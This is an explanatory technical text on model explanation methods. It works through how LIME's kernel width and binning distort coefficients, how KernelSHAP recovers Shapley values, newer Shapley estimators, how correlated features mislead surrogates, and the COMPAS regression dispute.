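Each line is the best fit for its neighbourhood. The function falls as $x$ passes through 0 and rises steeply beyond 1, and the wider samples contain more of the steep part. The useful width depends on the change in $x$ that the analyst has in mind. A tiny increase from 0 lowers the output, an increase to 1 leaves it unchanged, and an increase to 2 raises it by 6. The analyst can't use fidelity to choose the width, because fidelity is higher at $s = 2$ than at $s = 1$ even though the slope is further from −1.

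LIME's kernel has the same effect as $s$. Weighting evenly spread samples by $\exp(-x^2/\sigma^2)$ gives the same line as drawing them from a normal distribution with $s = \sigma/\sqrt{2}$. KernelSHAP fits a similar regression, but its weights depend on how many features are present. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the distribution of perturbed samples as one of five choices that determine an attribution. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and they trace many disagreements between methods to these assumptions.

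For tabular data, the default width is so large that the explanation is hardly local. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features, while Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give it as $\tfrac{3}{4}\sqrt{d}$. A sample that differs from the case in every feature still gets 51% of the full weight under the first formula and 41% under the second. If all samples had equal weight, a feature's coefficient would be the average output inside the case's bin minus the average output outside it, regardless of the case's other features.

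In the hospital's network from the previous section, for instance, the drug's effect was +2 for patients over 65 and −2 for younger ones, so LIME should find an effect of 2 for a patient over 65 who takes the drug. With the three features of that example, the default width gives a coefficient of only 0.2 to 0.3, because the younger patients count almost as much as the older ones. Narrowing the width to 0.5 raises the coefficient to 1.5.

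### When the coefficients follow the gradient

The gradient is the list of a function's slopes with respect to its features. For a linear function these slopes are the same everywhere, so there is no doubt about what a good explanation should contain. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore worked out what LIME reports for linear functions when it has plenty of samples. Their result comes down to

$$\text{coefficient of } x_j = a_j \times \left( m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}} \right) ,$$

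where $a_j$ is the true slope, $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average of $x_j$ over samples inside the case's bin, and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is the same average over samples outside it. A feature that the function ignores has $a_j = 0$ and gets a coefficient of zero, as it should. But the factor in brackets differs from feature to feature, and it can be zero for a feature that matters.

*Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, Garreau and von Luxburg, applies a simplified LIME to the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that have no effect. This version weights samples by their actual distance from the case. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for $x_1$ and −4.1 for $x_2$, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ was zero but that of $x_1$ wasn't, because the weighted averages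 of $x_2$ inside and outside the bin happen to be equal at that width. A user who saw only this explanation would conclude that $x_2$ has no influence.

In the standard software, the weights depend only on the bins, so the coefficients of a linear function are affected by the number of bins but not by the kernel width. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the case has the value 1. With four bins, the case's bin runs from 0 to 5 and has an average of 2.5, while the other three average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the case falls in the middle one, which runs from −2 to 2. The averages inside and outside that bin are both 0, so the coefficient is 0 however steep the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment with ten features, and going from four bins to five reduced all ten coefficients to zero.

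A negative coefficient doesn't mean that raising the feature would lower the output, though it is often read that way. The sign depends on which side of the average the case lies. With four bins, the same formula gives a case with the value −1 a coefficient of −3.33 times the slope.

With non-linear models the width matters again. For a model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found that one coefficient changed sign as they varied the width, and that all the coefficients shrank to zero as the width approached zero. At a tiny width, nearly all the weight falls on samples in the same bins as the case being explained, which are rows of ones. The regression has almost nothing to compare them with, so a small penalty in the software pulls the coefficients to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore advise large widths and consider the default satisfactory. Shrestha and colleagues object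 that the default "cannot be regarded as truly local". Both points are sound, so a user of the standard software has to give up some reliability or some locality.

The theory is more reassuring for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives formulas for LIME's coefficients and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that the coefficients for smooth models resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients average the model's slopes along a path from a reference image to the actual one, so even here the coefficients describe the model's behavior over a range of inputs rather than its slope at the image itself.

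### Why repeated runs differ

Each run of LIME draws new random samples, so two runs on the same case and network can give different coefficients. With $x^3 - x$ and $s = 1$, runs of 100 queries give a slope of about 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.65 between runs. With 10,000 queries, the standard deviation falls to 0.065. If the function were a straight line, all samples would lie on it and every run would give the same slope. The slopes vary because the surrogate doesn't fit the function exactly, and each run samples different errors in the fit. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out another source of variation for tabular data. The software draws a random value inside each bin, which changes the network's output but not the zeros and ones that the surrogate receives.

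Ribeiro and colleagues called their method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weighting, but later measurements are less favourable. *S-LIME* (2021) applied LIME 100 times to a 500-tree random forest's prediction for one case from a breast-cancer dataset. LIME selected only three features consistently, and even those changed order from run to run.

More queries reduce the inconsistency. Garreau and von Luxburg's error bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving the random error takes about four times as many queries. That is practical for a small model, but Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image network. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that limiting the queries is the most effective way to save time but makes the inconsistency worse. A narrow kernel also makes it worse, because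 LIME draws samples from the whole range of the data and then gives most of them almost no weight.

Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeat the same explanation, but another seed might give a different one. Using training cases near the one of interest avoids random sampling, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that this can approximate the model badly where training cases are sparse. Running LIME many times and measuring how well the runs agree is a more informative check. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls explanations stable when repeated runs under the same conditions are statistically equal. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes two indices for this. One compares which features the runs select, and the other compares the weights they give to the selected features.

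### Better samples and more flexible surrogates

HF-LIME, by Shrestha and colleagues, changes both the samples and the surrogate. It draws its samples from a ball around the case, so it doesn't query distant points that would hardly count. It fits a sum of hinge functions instead of a straight line. Each hinge function is zero up to some value of a feature and rises or falls steadily from there. For $x^3 - x$, such a surrogate could slope down near 0 and up further out.

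Tests of HF-LIME on five datasets, with three kinds of model and six widths, measured the typical gap between the surrogate's and the model's probabilities on 50,000 fresh samples. On average, HF-LIME's gap was 64.8% smaller than LIME's. LEMON, a 2023 method that uses the same sampling as HF-LIME but a linear surrogate, reduced the gap by 47%, so most of the improvement came from better samples. For a neural network trained on the wine data, at the default width, the gap was 0.50 for LIME, 0.27 for LEMON and 0.20 for HF-LIME. On the breast-cancer data at the same width, LEMON's gap was smaller than HF-LIME's, at 0.23 against 0.29. The test samples came from the distribution that LEMON and HF-LIME use for fitting, which may have put LIME at a disadvantage.

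A flexible surrogate is also harder to summarize with one number per feature. HF-LIME adds up the coefficients of all the hinges that involve a feature, apparently including hinges that are flat at the case being explained. The surrogate as a whole matches the network more closely than LIME's, but this sum may not describe the network better than LIME's coefficient.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a different surrogate. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the perturbed samples and convert it into a small neural network whose splits are gradual instead of sharp. They then train this surrogate further, adjusting its splits to match the network being explained more closely. The network being explained had four hidden layers, and they trained it on eight datasets in turn.

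| Dataset | Fidelity $R^2$, linear surrogate | Fidelity $R^2$, neural tree | Stability, linear surrogate | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

Fidelity rose on seven of the eight datasets, raising the average from 0.51 to 0.75. An ordinary decision tree averaged 0.60, and on California Housing it scored 0.890, which accounted for most of the gain there. Stability, measured here as the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs, fell on all eight datasets, though mostly by little. A stability of 1 means that the explanations all have the same proportions. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs can help to find the most faithful explanation, but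 this would require a way to recognise it among the others, which someone who runs the method once doesn't have.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) keeps the surrogate simple but changes where the samples lie. If a classifier is very sure about a case, nearly all of the altered copies may get the same answer, so they give the surrogate little information about what would change it. ABLE takes points close to the case and looks for the smallest change to each that flips the classifier's answer, a technique known as an adversarial attack. A second attack flips the answer back. The two resulting points lie just on either side of the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. ABLE fits its surrogate to 150 such pairs, using logistic regression, which converts the output of a linear formula into a probability.

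Khadka and colleagues compared ABLE with LIME on 18 networks, three for each of six datasets. The average fidelity was 0.906 for the best version of ABLE and 0.502 for LIME. On one network that classifies types of forest cover, ABLE scored 0.972 and LIME scored 0.026. The comparison isn't quite even, because each method had to match the network only in its own neighbourhood, and a small neighbourhood can be much easier to match, as the $x^3 - x$ example shows. But widening ABLE's radius from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered its fidelity only from 0.908 to 0.890, so the size of the neighbourhood probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

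To test stability, the researchers added a little noise to the case and compared the five most important features before and after. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists with four features in common score 0.67. The most stable version of ABLE averaged 0.932, and LIME averaged 0.878. The test didn't measure how much explanations of the same input vary between runs.

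Three of the four versions of ABLE use the network's gradients. The fourth uses only the network's outputs and reached a fidelity of 0.831, but it took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME. ABLE also measures something slightly different from LIME. For a loan applicant whose score is far above the threshold, ABLE's coefficients describe which features matter at the point where approval turns into refusal. Those may not be the features that would move the score most if the applicant's own form changed slightly.

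## How does KernelSHAP obtain Shapley values from a regression?

Like LIME, KernelSHAP explains one prediction by fitting a weighted linear surrogate to the network's outputs for altered copies of the case. Its weights come from a fixed formula, so there is no kernel width to choose. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and proved that these weights make the surrogate's coefficients equal to Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these values in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

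### The value function

Here the players are the features, and the proceeds are the network's output. Dividing them requires a rule that gives the output when only some of the features count as present. This rule is the value function $v(S)$, where $S$ is the set of present features. Most networks can't leave an input blank, so the simplest rule takes the absent features from a baseline, which is a fixed reference input $b$:

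$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar{S}}) .$$

The features in $S$ keep their values from the case $x$, and the others take their values from the baseline $b$. So $v(\emptyset)$ is the output for $b$, and $v(N)$, where $N$ is the full set of features, is the output for $x$. Other rules give the absent features values drawn from the data, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree with Lundberg and Lee about how to draw them.

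Take the function $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 x_3$, the case $(1, 1, 1)$ and a baseline of zeros. Three features have eight subsets:

| Present features | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 |
| all three | 3 |

The output is 3 for the case and 0 for the baseline. The Shapley values divide this difference of 3 among the three features.

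### The Shapley value

A feature's contribution to a subset is the change in $v$ when the feature joins it. Feature 2 contributes nothing to the subset that holds only feature 1, but it contributes 1 to the subset that holds features 1 and 3. The Shapley value averages these contributions:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k}^{-1} \sum_{|S| = k, \; i \notin S} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big) .$$

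The inner sum adds the contributions of feature $i$ to all subsets of size $k$ that lack it. The binomial coefficient is the number of such subsets, so dividing by it gives the average contribution for that size. The outer sum averages over the $n$ possible sizes, so every size counts equally.

An easier way to compute the same number by hand is to add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average what feature $i$ adds across the orders. In the example, feature 2 adds 1 in the half of the orders where feature 3 comes before it and 0 in the other half, so its Shapley value is 0.5. By the same reasoning, feature 3 also gets 0.5. Feature 1 adds 2 in every order, so it gets 2.

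Shapley proved that no other division has all of the following properties, which Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, list by their usual names:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Null player: a feature that never contributes anything gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every subset get equal values.
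- Additivity: if $v$ is the sum of two functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values for the two.

Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different list, which includes consistency. This property requires that if the network changes so that a feature's contribution to every subset grows or stays the same, the feature's value does not fall.

LIME's coefficients and intercept are not guaranteed to add up to the network's output. For the review "not bad" in the previous section, LIME's surrogate predicted 0.77 for the full text, while the network gave 0.8. With the empty text as the baseline, the Shapley values are 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad", and adding them to the baseline output of 0.5 gives exactly 0.8.

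### The regression

KernelSHAP's surrogate starts from the baseline output and adds one coefficient for each present feature:

$$g(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i .$$

The coefficients are those that minimise

$$\sum_{S} w(|S|) \, \big( v(S) - g(S) \big)^2 , \qquad w(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k} \, k \, (n-k)} ,$$

where $k$ is the number of present features. For the empty set and the full set, the formula for $w$ divides by zero. Lundberg and Lee read this as an infinite weight, which means that the surrogate must be exactly right on these two sets. The sum therefore covers only the subsets in between, and the coefficients have to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

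Solving this regression gives the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988.

With three features, $w(1)$ and $w(2)$ are both 1/3, so the weights make no difference and ordinary least squares is enough. The total must be 3. The surrogate's output for features 2 and 3 is therefore $3 - \phi_1$, and its error there is $1 - (3 - \phi_1) = \phi_1 - 2$. Rewriting the other two-feature subsets in the same way gives a sum of squared errors of

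$$2(\phi_1 - 2)^2 + \phi_2^2 + (\phi_2 - 1)^2 + \phi_3^2 + (\phi_3 - 1)^2 .$$

Each coefficient can now be chosen separately. The best values are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3 as required and match the averages over orders.

The surrogate still doesn't fit $v$. Its output is 0.5 too high for four of the subsets: feature 2 alone, feature 3 alone, features 1 and 2, and features 1 and 3. Its fidelity over the six subsets in the regression is $R^2 = 0.79$. More queries can't improve this, because the regression has already used every subset and a sum of separate coefficients can't represent the product $x_2 x_3$. Yet the coefficients are the exact Shapley values. Low fidelity is therefore evidence that adding up the values of the present features predicts the output for a partial set poorly, not that the Shapley values are wrong.

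### Why these weights?

The formula for the weights looks arbitrary, but comparing two features shows where it comes from. Let $T$ be any subset that contains neither feature $i$ nor feature $j$. Subtracting the Shapley value of $j$ from that of $i$ and collecting terms gives

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{T} \frac{v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})}{\binom{n-2}{|T|}} .$$

This is an average of how much better the network "scores" with $i$ than with $j$, in which every size of $T$ counts equally.

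In the regression, setting the derivatives to zero leads to a similar formula. As long as the weights depend only on a subset's size, the difference between two coefficients is a weighted average of the same terms $v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})$. It equals the Shapley difference if every size of $T$ counts equally here too. There are $\binom{n-2}{k-1}$ subsets of size $k$ that contain $i$ but not $j$, so each must have a weight proportional to one over that number. KernelSHAP's weight can be rewritten as exactly that:

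$$w(k) = \frac{1}{n \binom{n-2}{k-1}} .$$

Both calculations then give the same total and the same difference between any two features' values, so they give every feature the same value. In the example, the difference between the values of features 1 and 2 is 1.5, the average of 2 (with $T$ empty) and 1 (with $T$ containing feature 3).

With more features, the weights become very uneven. For ten features, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five has a weight of 0.0014. So a copy of the case with nine of its ten features missing counts as much as a copy with only one missing. LIME's kernel gives more weight to copies that are close to the case. KernelSHAP also explains a single case, but it isn't local in that sense, since it gives the network's behaviour near the baseline as much weight as its behaviour near the case.

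### Sampling the subsets

The exact calculation takes $2^n$ queries, which is over a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP therefore draws a random sample of subsets, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and solves the regression on the sample.

In the three-feature example, suppose the sample contains only the empty set, the full set, feature 1 alone and feature 2 alone. The regression then sets $\phi_1$ to 2 and $\phi_2$ to 0, and the fixed total leaves 1 for $\phi_3$. This surrogate fits all four queries exactly, but two of its three coefficients are wrong. If the sample had contained feature 3 alone instead of feature 2 alone, the two wrong values would have been swapped.

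A standard remedy is paired sampling. Whenever the method draws a subset, it also queries the complement, the features that the subset lacks. In the example, this adds two queries, one with features 2 and 3 and one with features 1 and 3. The sum of squared errors becomes $2(\phi_1 - 2)^2 + \phi_2^2 + (\phi_2 - 1)^2$, which is smallest at $\phi_1 = 2$ and $\phi_2 = 0.5$. Since the three values must sum to the total, $\phi_3 = 0.5$. All three values are now correct, though two subsets remain unqueried. In Musco and Witter's experiments with their own estimator, pairing cut the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more.

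Although a poor fit doesn't make the exact Shapley values wrong, it does make them harder to estimate from a sample. Musco and Witter prove a bound for their estimator:

$$\frac{\lVert \tilde{\phi} - \phi \rVert^2}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2} \le \varepsilon \gamma .$$

The left-hand side is the squared error of the estimates $\tilde{\phi}$, relative to the squared size of the true values. $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of queries increases. For a fixed chance of failure, the required number of queries grows in proportion to $n \log n + n/\varepsilon$, which is far less than $2^n$.

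$\gamma$ measures how badly the best linear surrogate fits $v$. It is the surrogate's squared error over all subsets, divided by the squared distance between its outputs and those of a surrogate that gives every feature an equal share of the total. In the example, the squared error is 1 and the squared distance is 3, so $\gamma$ is 1/3. If a network has no interactions between features, $\gamma$ is zero and a small sample gives the exact Shapley values. In Musco and Witter's tests, the errors of all the regression-based estimators rose with $\gamma$, so it seems to reflect a real difficulty in estimation and not just an artifact of the proof.

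### Newer estimators

Musco and Witter's own method, Leverage SHAP, changes only how subsets are sampled. It picks a subset size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then picks a random subset of that size. A subset's chance of being picked is proportional to its leverage score, which measures how much information that subset's row adds to the regression. With ten features, KernelSHAP takes about 39% of its sample from subsets of one or nine features, compared with 22% for Leverage SHAP.

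In a comparison on eight datasets, with ten queries per feature, the average relative squared error was 0.053 for KernelSHAP without pairing, 0.0085 for the optimised version in the standard SHAP software, and 0.0044 for Leverage SHAP. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 23%, 9% and 7% of the size of the Shapley values. Most of the improvement therefore came from pairing and from not drawing the same subset twice, both of which the standard software already does. The models tested were ensembles of decision trees, for which exact Shapley values are quick to compute.

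Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replace the linear surrogate with a more flexible one and then correct its mistakes. By the additivity property,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g)$$

for any surrogate $g$. Their method fits an ensemble of decision trees to the queried subsets and computes the Shapley values of the trees exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of the remaining error, $v - g$, from queries that it held back from the fitting, and adds them. If the trees fit well, the correction is small and so is its random error. If they fit badly, the estimates become noisier, but they are still right on average.

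With 40 queries per feature, the tree-based version's mean squared error over eight datasets was 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling (which averages over random orders of the features), 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. The models tested on the smaller datasets were neural networks. On one of these datasets, the Adult census records, the error was about 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, but on real-estate prices it was slightly higher. With very few queries, there is too little data to fit the trees well, and KernelSHAP is more accurate.

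Adding products of features to the surrogate can also improve its fit. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) fit a polynomial to $v$ and prove that its coefficients still give the Shapley values once each product's coefficient is divided equally among the features in it. In the three-feature example, the polynomial has a coefficient of 2 for feature 1 and 1 for the product of features 2 and 3. Dividing the product's coefficient equally between features 2 and 3 again gives Shapley values of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, but this surrogate fits $v$ exactly.

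They also prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives the same estimates as a paired polynomial with all the two-feature products, if the sample is large enough to fit the polynomial. Pairing thus accounts for two-feature interactions without extra computation. This generalises a 2025 result by Mayer and Wüthrich, who showed that paired KernelSHAP is exact when a network has no interactions among more than two features, as in the example above. With paired sampling, a polynomial is therefore worth the extra computation only if it includes products of three features.

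Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on 15 value functions, including image classifiers and a language model that judged 14-word excerpts from film reviews. The polynomial gave the best results on five of the tabular datasets when it included all three-feature products. The gains were modest for functions of 60 features or more. A crime dataset with 101 features has 166,650 three-feature products, and the tests allowed at most 20,000 queries, so the polynomial could include only a fraction of these products.

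Of the other methods, only the tree-based estimator did about as well, but it had an advantage because the tabular models were made of trees. It did poorly on one artificial function of 60 features. Musco and Witter took part in all three studies, so an independent group's comparison on large neural networks would be more convincing. For a few dozen features and a modest number of queries, paired sampling is the safest improvement because it needs no further modelling choices.

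### What the number means

A better estimator gives a more precise Shapley value, but the value is still an average contribution over subsets, relative to a baseline. In the example, feature 2 has a Shapley value of 0.5. At the case itself, the slope with respect to $x_2$ is 1, and changing $x_2$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1. If $x_3$ were 0, the same change would not affect the output. The Shapley value is the average of these two effects, and switching feature 2 on or off never changes the output by 0.5.

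The average can even have the opposite sign to the input effect. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, +1. Removing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5, although the positive Shapley value might suggest that the score would fall.

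A feature can also get a positive value when removing it would change nothing. In another of Lundberg and Lee's examples, three men take a quiz as a group and earn a dollar for each question the best scorer gets right. They get 5, 4 and 0 answers right, so they earn $5. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, but the group would still have earned $5 without the second man.

Lundberg and Lee showed these two examples to 30 and 52 people respectively and asked them to divide the credit. Their answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with the values from the other methods tested, including LIME. This supports Shapley values as a way to share out credit, but the study didn't test whether people who read them can predict what the model will do when an input changes. The sickness score example suggests they could easily get it wrong.

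The choice of baseline matters as much as the average. If the baseline for $x_3$ in the three-feature example is 1 instead of 0, the Shapley values become 2, 1 and 0. Feature 3 loses its entire share, although neither the network nor the case has changed, because the feature now has the same value in both inputs. For a linear function and a fixed baseline, the general rule is

$$\phi_i = a_i (x_i - b_i) ,$$

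where $a_i$ is the slope. An applicant whose income equals the baseline income gets a value of zero for income, however steep the slope. Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including all zeros, the population average and, for images, a blurred copy. Each of them asks a different question about the same prediction, so a Shapley value is hard to interpret unless its baseline is reported with it.

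Giving every subset size equal weight is also a choice. Witter and colleagues treat Shapley values as part of a larger family that also includes Banzhaf values. Banzhaf values give every subset the same weight, so the middle sizes, which have the most subsets, get more total weight. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros, a feature contributes only when the other two are present. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/3, and its Banzhaf value is 1/4. Every member of the family satisfies the null-player, symmetry and additivity properties. Only Shapley values also always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, so the case for preferring them depends on whether the analyst needs to divide that whole difference among the features.

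## What do correlated features do to a fitted surrogate?

Two features are correlated when they tend to rise together or when one tends to fall as the other rises. A surrogate fitted to such data can closely reproduce a network's outputs and still give weight to a feature the network ignores. This happens because few or no records show one feature changing while the other stays the same.

### A perfect fit with a wrong weight

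Suppose a network computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2$, so it ignores $x_2$. The data contain only three combinations of the features, and an analyst fits a linear surrogate to the network's outputs on those combinations. The best fit is $x_1 + 2x_2$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | In the data? | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 | 3 |

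The surrogate's fidelity on the data is $R^2 = 1$, yet it gives $x_2$ a weight of 2 because it needs $x_2$ to imitate a curve. The network's output rises faster between $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = 2$ than between $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$. A straight line can't do that, but $x_2$ switches from 0 to 1 exactly where the extra rise is needed. With $x_1$ alone, a linear surrogate reaches a fidelity of only 0.92, so the analyst might wrongly take the improvement from adding $x_2$ as evidence that the network uses it.

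Testing the surrogate on fresh records wouldn't reveal the error. If the file held a million records with only these three combinations, the surrogate would match the network on every one. So would any formula of the form

$$t \, x_1^2 + (1 - t)(x_1 + 2x_2) ,$$

whatever the value of $t$. The weight on $x_2$ in this family is $2(1-t)$, which can be any number at all. Statisticians say that such a weight is not identified, meaning that the data are compatible with more than one value and more data of the same kind won't narrow the choice.

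A single query at (1, 1) shows that the surrogate is wrong, since the network outputs 1 and the surrogate predicts 3. If the analyst adds this query and refits, the surrogate becomes $2x_1 - 0.5$. Its fidelity falls to 0.89 on the four points, but its weight on $x_2$ is now correctly zero.

### How weight spreads to an unused feature

A network can be perfectly linear and still get a misleading surrogate. Take $f = 3x_1$, with both features scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Ordinary least squares finds the right coefficients, 3 and 0. But many analysts add a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients by adding their squares to the quantity being minimised:

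$$\mathbb{E}\left[ (f - b_1 x_1 - b_2 x_2)^2 \right] + 0.1 \, (b_1^2 + b_2^2) .$$

The correct coefficients have no error but a penalty of 0.9. Moving some of the weight to $x_2$ hardly affects the fit, because $x_2$ is nearly a copy of $x_1$. It also lowers the penalty, because two moderate coefficients have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. The best compromise has an error of 0.13 and a penalty of 0.52.

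| Surrogate | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, both features | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ridge, both features | 2.175 | 0.675 | 0.985 |
| Least squares, $x_2$ only | – | 2.7 | 0.81 |

If the features were uncorrelated, the same ridge penalty would shrink the coefficient of $x_1$ to 2.73 and leave that of $x_2$ at 0. A lasso penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the absolute coefficients gives 2.95 and 0 even at a correlation of 0.9, because splitting one large coefficient into two moderate ones with the same total doesn't reduce the penalty. So a difference between ridge and lasso results in which features appear to matter may come entirely from the penalty.

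The last row of the table shows the same effect as the lender's file without postcodes.

Correlation also makes coefficients less stable, even without a penalty. When a linear surrogate doesn't fit exactly and its errors behave like random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a coefficient over repeated samples of $n$ queries is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n \, (1 - \rho^2)} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardised features. At a correlation of 0.9, the analyst needs about five times as many queries as with uncorrelated features to get the same precision. At 0.99 it takes about fifty times as many.

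### Variance shares that overlap

First-order Sobol' indices, the variance shares described earlier, add up to at most 1 when features are independent, but can add up to more when features are correlated. For $f = 3x_1$, the index of $x_1$ is 1, since $x_1$ determines the output. If the two features follow a joint normal distribution, the average output for a given value of $x_2$ is $2.7x_2$. The variance of that average is 7.29, out of a total of 9, so the index of $x_2$ is 0.81 and the two indices add up to 1.81.

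The total indices don't help either. Holding $x_2$ fixed leaves 19% of the output's variance, so the total index of $x_1$ is 0.19. When features are independent, a feature's total index is never smaller than its first-order index, but here the total index is less than a fifth of the first-order index.

The statisticians Art Owen and Clémentine Prieur have argued for using Shapley values to divide the variance among dependent inputs, which gives shares known as Shapley effects. The value of a set of features is the fraction of the output's variance predictable from those features alone, which here is 1 for $x_1$, 0.81 for $x_2$ and 1 for both. $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.19 if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.595. $x_2$ adds 0.81 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 0.405.

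These shares are never negative and always add up to 1, but 40% of the variance is now attributed to $x_2$, which the network doesn't read. In this example, the Shapley effect of $x_2$ is $\rho^2/2$, so it approaches one half as the two features become identical. That is a reasonable answer for someone who can't observe $x_1$ and wants to know how well $x_2$ would predict the output, but editing $x_2$ still doesn't change the output.

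### The dispute over COMPAS

Correlated features were central to a well-known dispute about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product from Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. COMPAS is a fixed formula, not a neural network, but outsiders who fit a regression to its scores face the same difficulties.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS recidivism scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to court records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicts whether each received a medium or high score rather than a low one. The features were race, sex, the number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, whether the person reoffended within two years, and age in three bands (under 25, 25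 to 45, and over 45). The coefficient for Black defendants relative to white defendants was 0.477 (standard error 0.069). ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after controlling for the other features.

That percentage depends on the defendant. The published coefficients give it for a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who was charged with a felony and did not reoffend. His probability of a higher score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. For an otherwise similar man under 25 with five prior offences, the probabilities are 76% and 83%, a relative difference of only 10%.

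Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, objected that the regression used the wrong functional form for age. In the Broward data, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If a surrogate doesn't capture the effect of age properly, the estimated effect of race can include part of the effect of age.

Suppose a score is 25 minus age for people under 25 and zero for everyone else, so race plays no part in it. Two racial groups, A and B, are the same size, and half of each is under 25. The young people in group A are all 20, and those in group B are all 23. A linear surrogate that includes only the group and an "under 25" band gives group A an extra 1.5 points, with a fidelity of 0.87. The band treats 20 and 23 as the same age, so the group coefficient absorbs some of the difference.

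To find the true shape of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues used Northpointe's documentation. It describes the raw score as a weighted sum in which only current age and age at first arrest lower the result. People of a given age should therefore have the lowest possible score if they have just been arrested for the first time and have no other risk factors. If the formula were linear in age, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line.

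For the general score, the lower edge of the data falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The edge for the violence score falls faster, by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22. By that estimate, age alone makes an 18-year-old's raw violence score 0.6 points higher than a 21-year-old's, although both belong to ProPublica's youngest age band.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder with four types of model, each fitted with and without race. The other features were criminal history, age and age at first arrest. For the general score, the typical errors were:

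| Model | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

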